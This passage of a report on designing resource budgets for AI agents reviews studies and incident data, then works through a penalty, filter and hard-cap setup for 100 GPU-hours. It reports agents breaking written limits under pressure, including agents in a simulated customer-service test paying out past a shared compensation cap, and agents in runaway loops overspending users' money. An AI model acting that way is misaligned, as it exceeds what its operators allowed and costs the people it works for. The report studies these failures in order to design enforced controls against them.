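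In a second paper, *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) describe pressure as the work still required divided by the resources left, and predict that an agent will break a rule once pressure exceeds a fixed penalty. This is the fixed-penalty problem applied to a budget, since pressure grows without bound as resources run out. In a simple version of their model, a penalty proportional to 1/m would grow at the same rate as pressure, so whether the agent broke the rule would depend on how much work remained. However, they present the equations as conceptual, and the paper reports the same experimental results as the first, so it adds no independent evidence.

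In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a shared budget by simulating a customer service department. Five agents with different roles dealt in turn with the same customer, who was seeking compensation. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval, but company policy capped the customer's total at $40 per quarter. The policy appeared only in an employee handbook that the agents could search, and no software enforced it.

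In 48 of 60 runs across ten models, total payments exceeded the shared cap. In 47 of those 48 runs, every payment was within the paying agent's own limit. In one run, three payments had brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and then the service recovery agent read the new total and paid $15.

In about two-thirds of the 48 overruns, the agent that took the total over the cap could already see the earlier total. But only about one in eight of these agents had searched for the policy, and only one mentioned the cap. The experiment may therefore measure agents' failure to look up a limit as much as their willingness to break one.

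The incentives discouraged the agent from checking a customer's payment history. The check took six simulated minutes, when most tickets had a target of six to ten, and a generous payment raised the agent's satisfaction score. With stronger warnings about performance, overruns rose from 22 of 30 runs to 26 of 30. After Ma and colleagues changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs with one model exceeded the cap, although this result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%.

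None of these experiments tests a barrier penalty. Their limits were written in a prompt or handbook, and breaking one did not lower a score that the agent had been trained to maximise. The experiments show that a written limit alone is unreliable, but they can't show how high the stakes must be before an agent overrides a trained penalty. For a shared budget, they suggest showing every agent the remaining total so that it doesn't have to take time to look it up, and having the payment tool block any payment above that total.

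### Do agents know what they have left?

Showing the remaining budget is easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, did this for web research agents with a component called Budget Tracker. After every tool call, it adds a note with the number of calls used and remaining. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, these were the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

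| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker, the agent did as well on a budget of 10 as it did without the tracker on a budget of 100, at 31% lower cost. But at a fixed budget of 10, adding the tracker raised spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The tracker's note instructs the agent to make the best use of the available resources, and the agent came closer to using them all. This helps when unspent budget is wasted, but it doesn't create a reserve.

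An agent also has to know how much it still needs, which is harder. Lin and colleagues tested this in the BAGEN study by recording five agents working without a budget limit, then collecting each agent's forecasts while replaying its runs. The tasks included puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the agents underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

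The paper describes the weak correlation mentioned earlier, about 0.35, in two ways. In the introduction, it is between task success and how often the predicted range contained the true cost. In a later section, it is between task success and predicting whether the task was still achievable. Either way, a designer can't assume that a more capable agent is a better forecaster. On the web search task, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better cost ranges.

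Agents were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run as soon as its agent called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

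Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish a puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, its predicted ranges for resource use contained the true figure only 47% of the time, and models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another. These forecasts are accurate enough to help decide when to give up, but not to estimate how many hours a job might use for a safety filter, which should rely on an enforced timeout instead.

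### What a hard cap adds

A hard cap still works even if the penalty is too weak, the agent misjudges a task's value or the filter's forecast is wrong. It limits the damage from mistakes the designer didn't anticipate, as long as the agent can't change the cap or the meter it relies on.

Agents can overspend when the cap is absent or badly built. Khan catalogues 63 confirmed overruns and 47 related entries, such as requests for missing budget features. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on a Claude Code session stuck in a loop. Khan found no case where the developers had prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, but two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries.

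Several entries come from frameworks with no spending limit, and others limited the wrong quantity. A cap on steps doesn't cap cost, because one step can be very expensive. In one reported incident, a single call used up to 2 million tokens. When Khan gave a looping agent a nominal budget of $0.0054 and relied on step or turn limits, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget.

Many tools add up the cost only after each call returns, so they allow one call too many. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and a $0.02 budget, five existing mechanisms overspent in all 30 of their runs. Khan's software, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never overspent. A four-line counter using the same estimates worked equally well for a single agent.

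A cap still has the drawbacks described earlier: it can cut off unsaved work, it gives the agent no reason to economise, and it can make the last job reckless. One maintainer of OpenAI's agent framework replied "We don't have anything amazing here right now" when asked about ending gracefully at the turn limit.

The penalty keeps resource use low in routine work, the filter protects the reserve when stakes are high, and the cap ends the run if the other two fail.

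### A worked setting for 100 GPU-hours

Suppose the agent runs jobs that usually take 1 hour, and a separate program kills any job that reaches 2. Saving takes 2 hours. The meter may read 3% low, and it may also miss up to half an hour of recent use. The designer could choose these settings:

| Meter reading | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 80 hours | The agent works without a penalty |
| From 80 hours | A penalty of 0.05(x − 80)² applies, where x is the hours spent on jobs |
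| 94 hours | The filter refuses any job that could take the reading past this point, so the agent can only save and stop |
| 96.5 hours | The hard cap ends the run |

The reserve is the 6 hours between 94 and 100. If the agent finishes its last job with the meter at 94, the reading may be missing half an hour of use. Saving takes another 2 hours, which brings the total to 96.5, just in time to avoid the cap. If something goes wrong and the cap ends the run, the reading may again be missing half an hour, which brings the total to 97. If the meter reads 3% low, those 97 hours are 100 real hours.

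This is half an hour more than the errors and the time needed for saving require alone. The cap needs the extra time because its own reading can be late, and any higher cap could exceed the budget.

The penalty is quadratic, which was the weakest of the four shapes compared at high stakes. The filter enforces the limit in those cases, so the penalty doesn't have to. The penalty never exceeds 9.8 units, so it avoids the infinite averages and enormous training targets that a barrier can produce. It excludes saving, so the agent isn't discouraged from finishing properly.

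The table shows how many hours the agent spends on jobs if each takes exactly 1 hour:

| Stakes s | Penalty only | Penalty and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 100 | 93 |
| 10 | 150 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 93 |

With the filter, the agent stops at 93 because a job started then could run for 2 hours and take the reading to 95. At s = 1,000, the 7 hours it doesn't use for jobs would be worth 7,000 units, although it needs 2 of them to save its work. If a task justifies using the reserve, the agent can save its work and ask an operator for a larger budget.

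In testing, the designer should confirm that the agent stops near 81 and 90 hours at low stakes and never starts a job after 92 hours, whatever the stakes. The cap should never end a run. If it does, the designer should find the cause before the next run. Possible causes include a job that restarted itself or a meter that misses more than half an hour of recent use.
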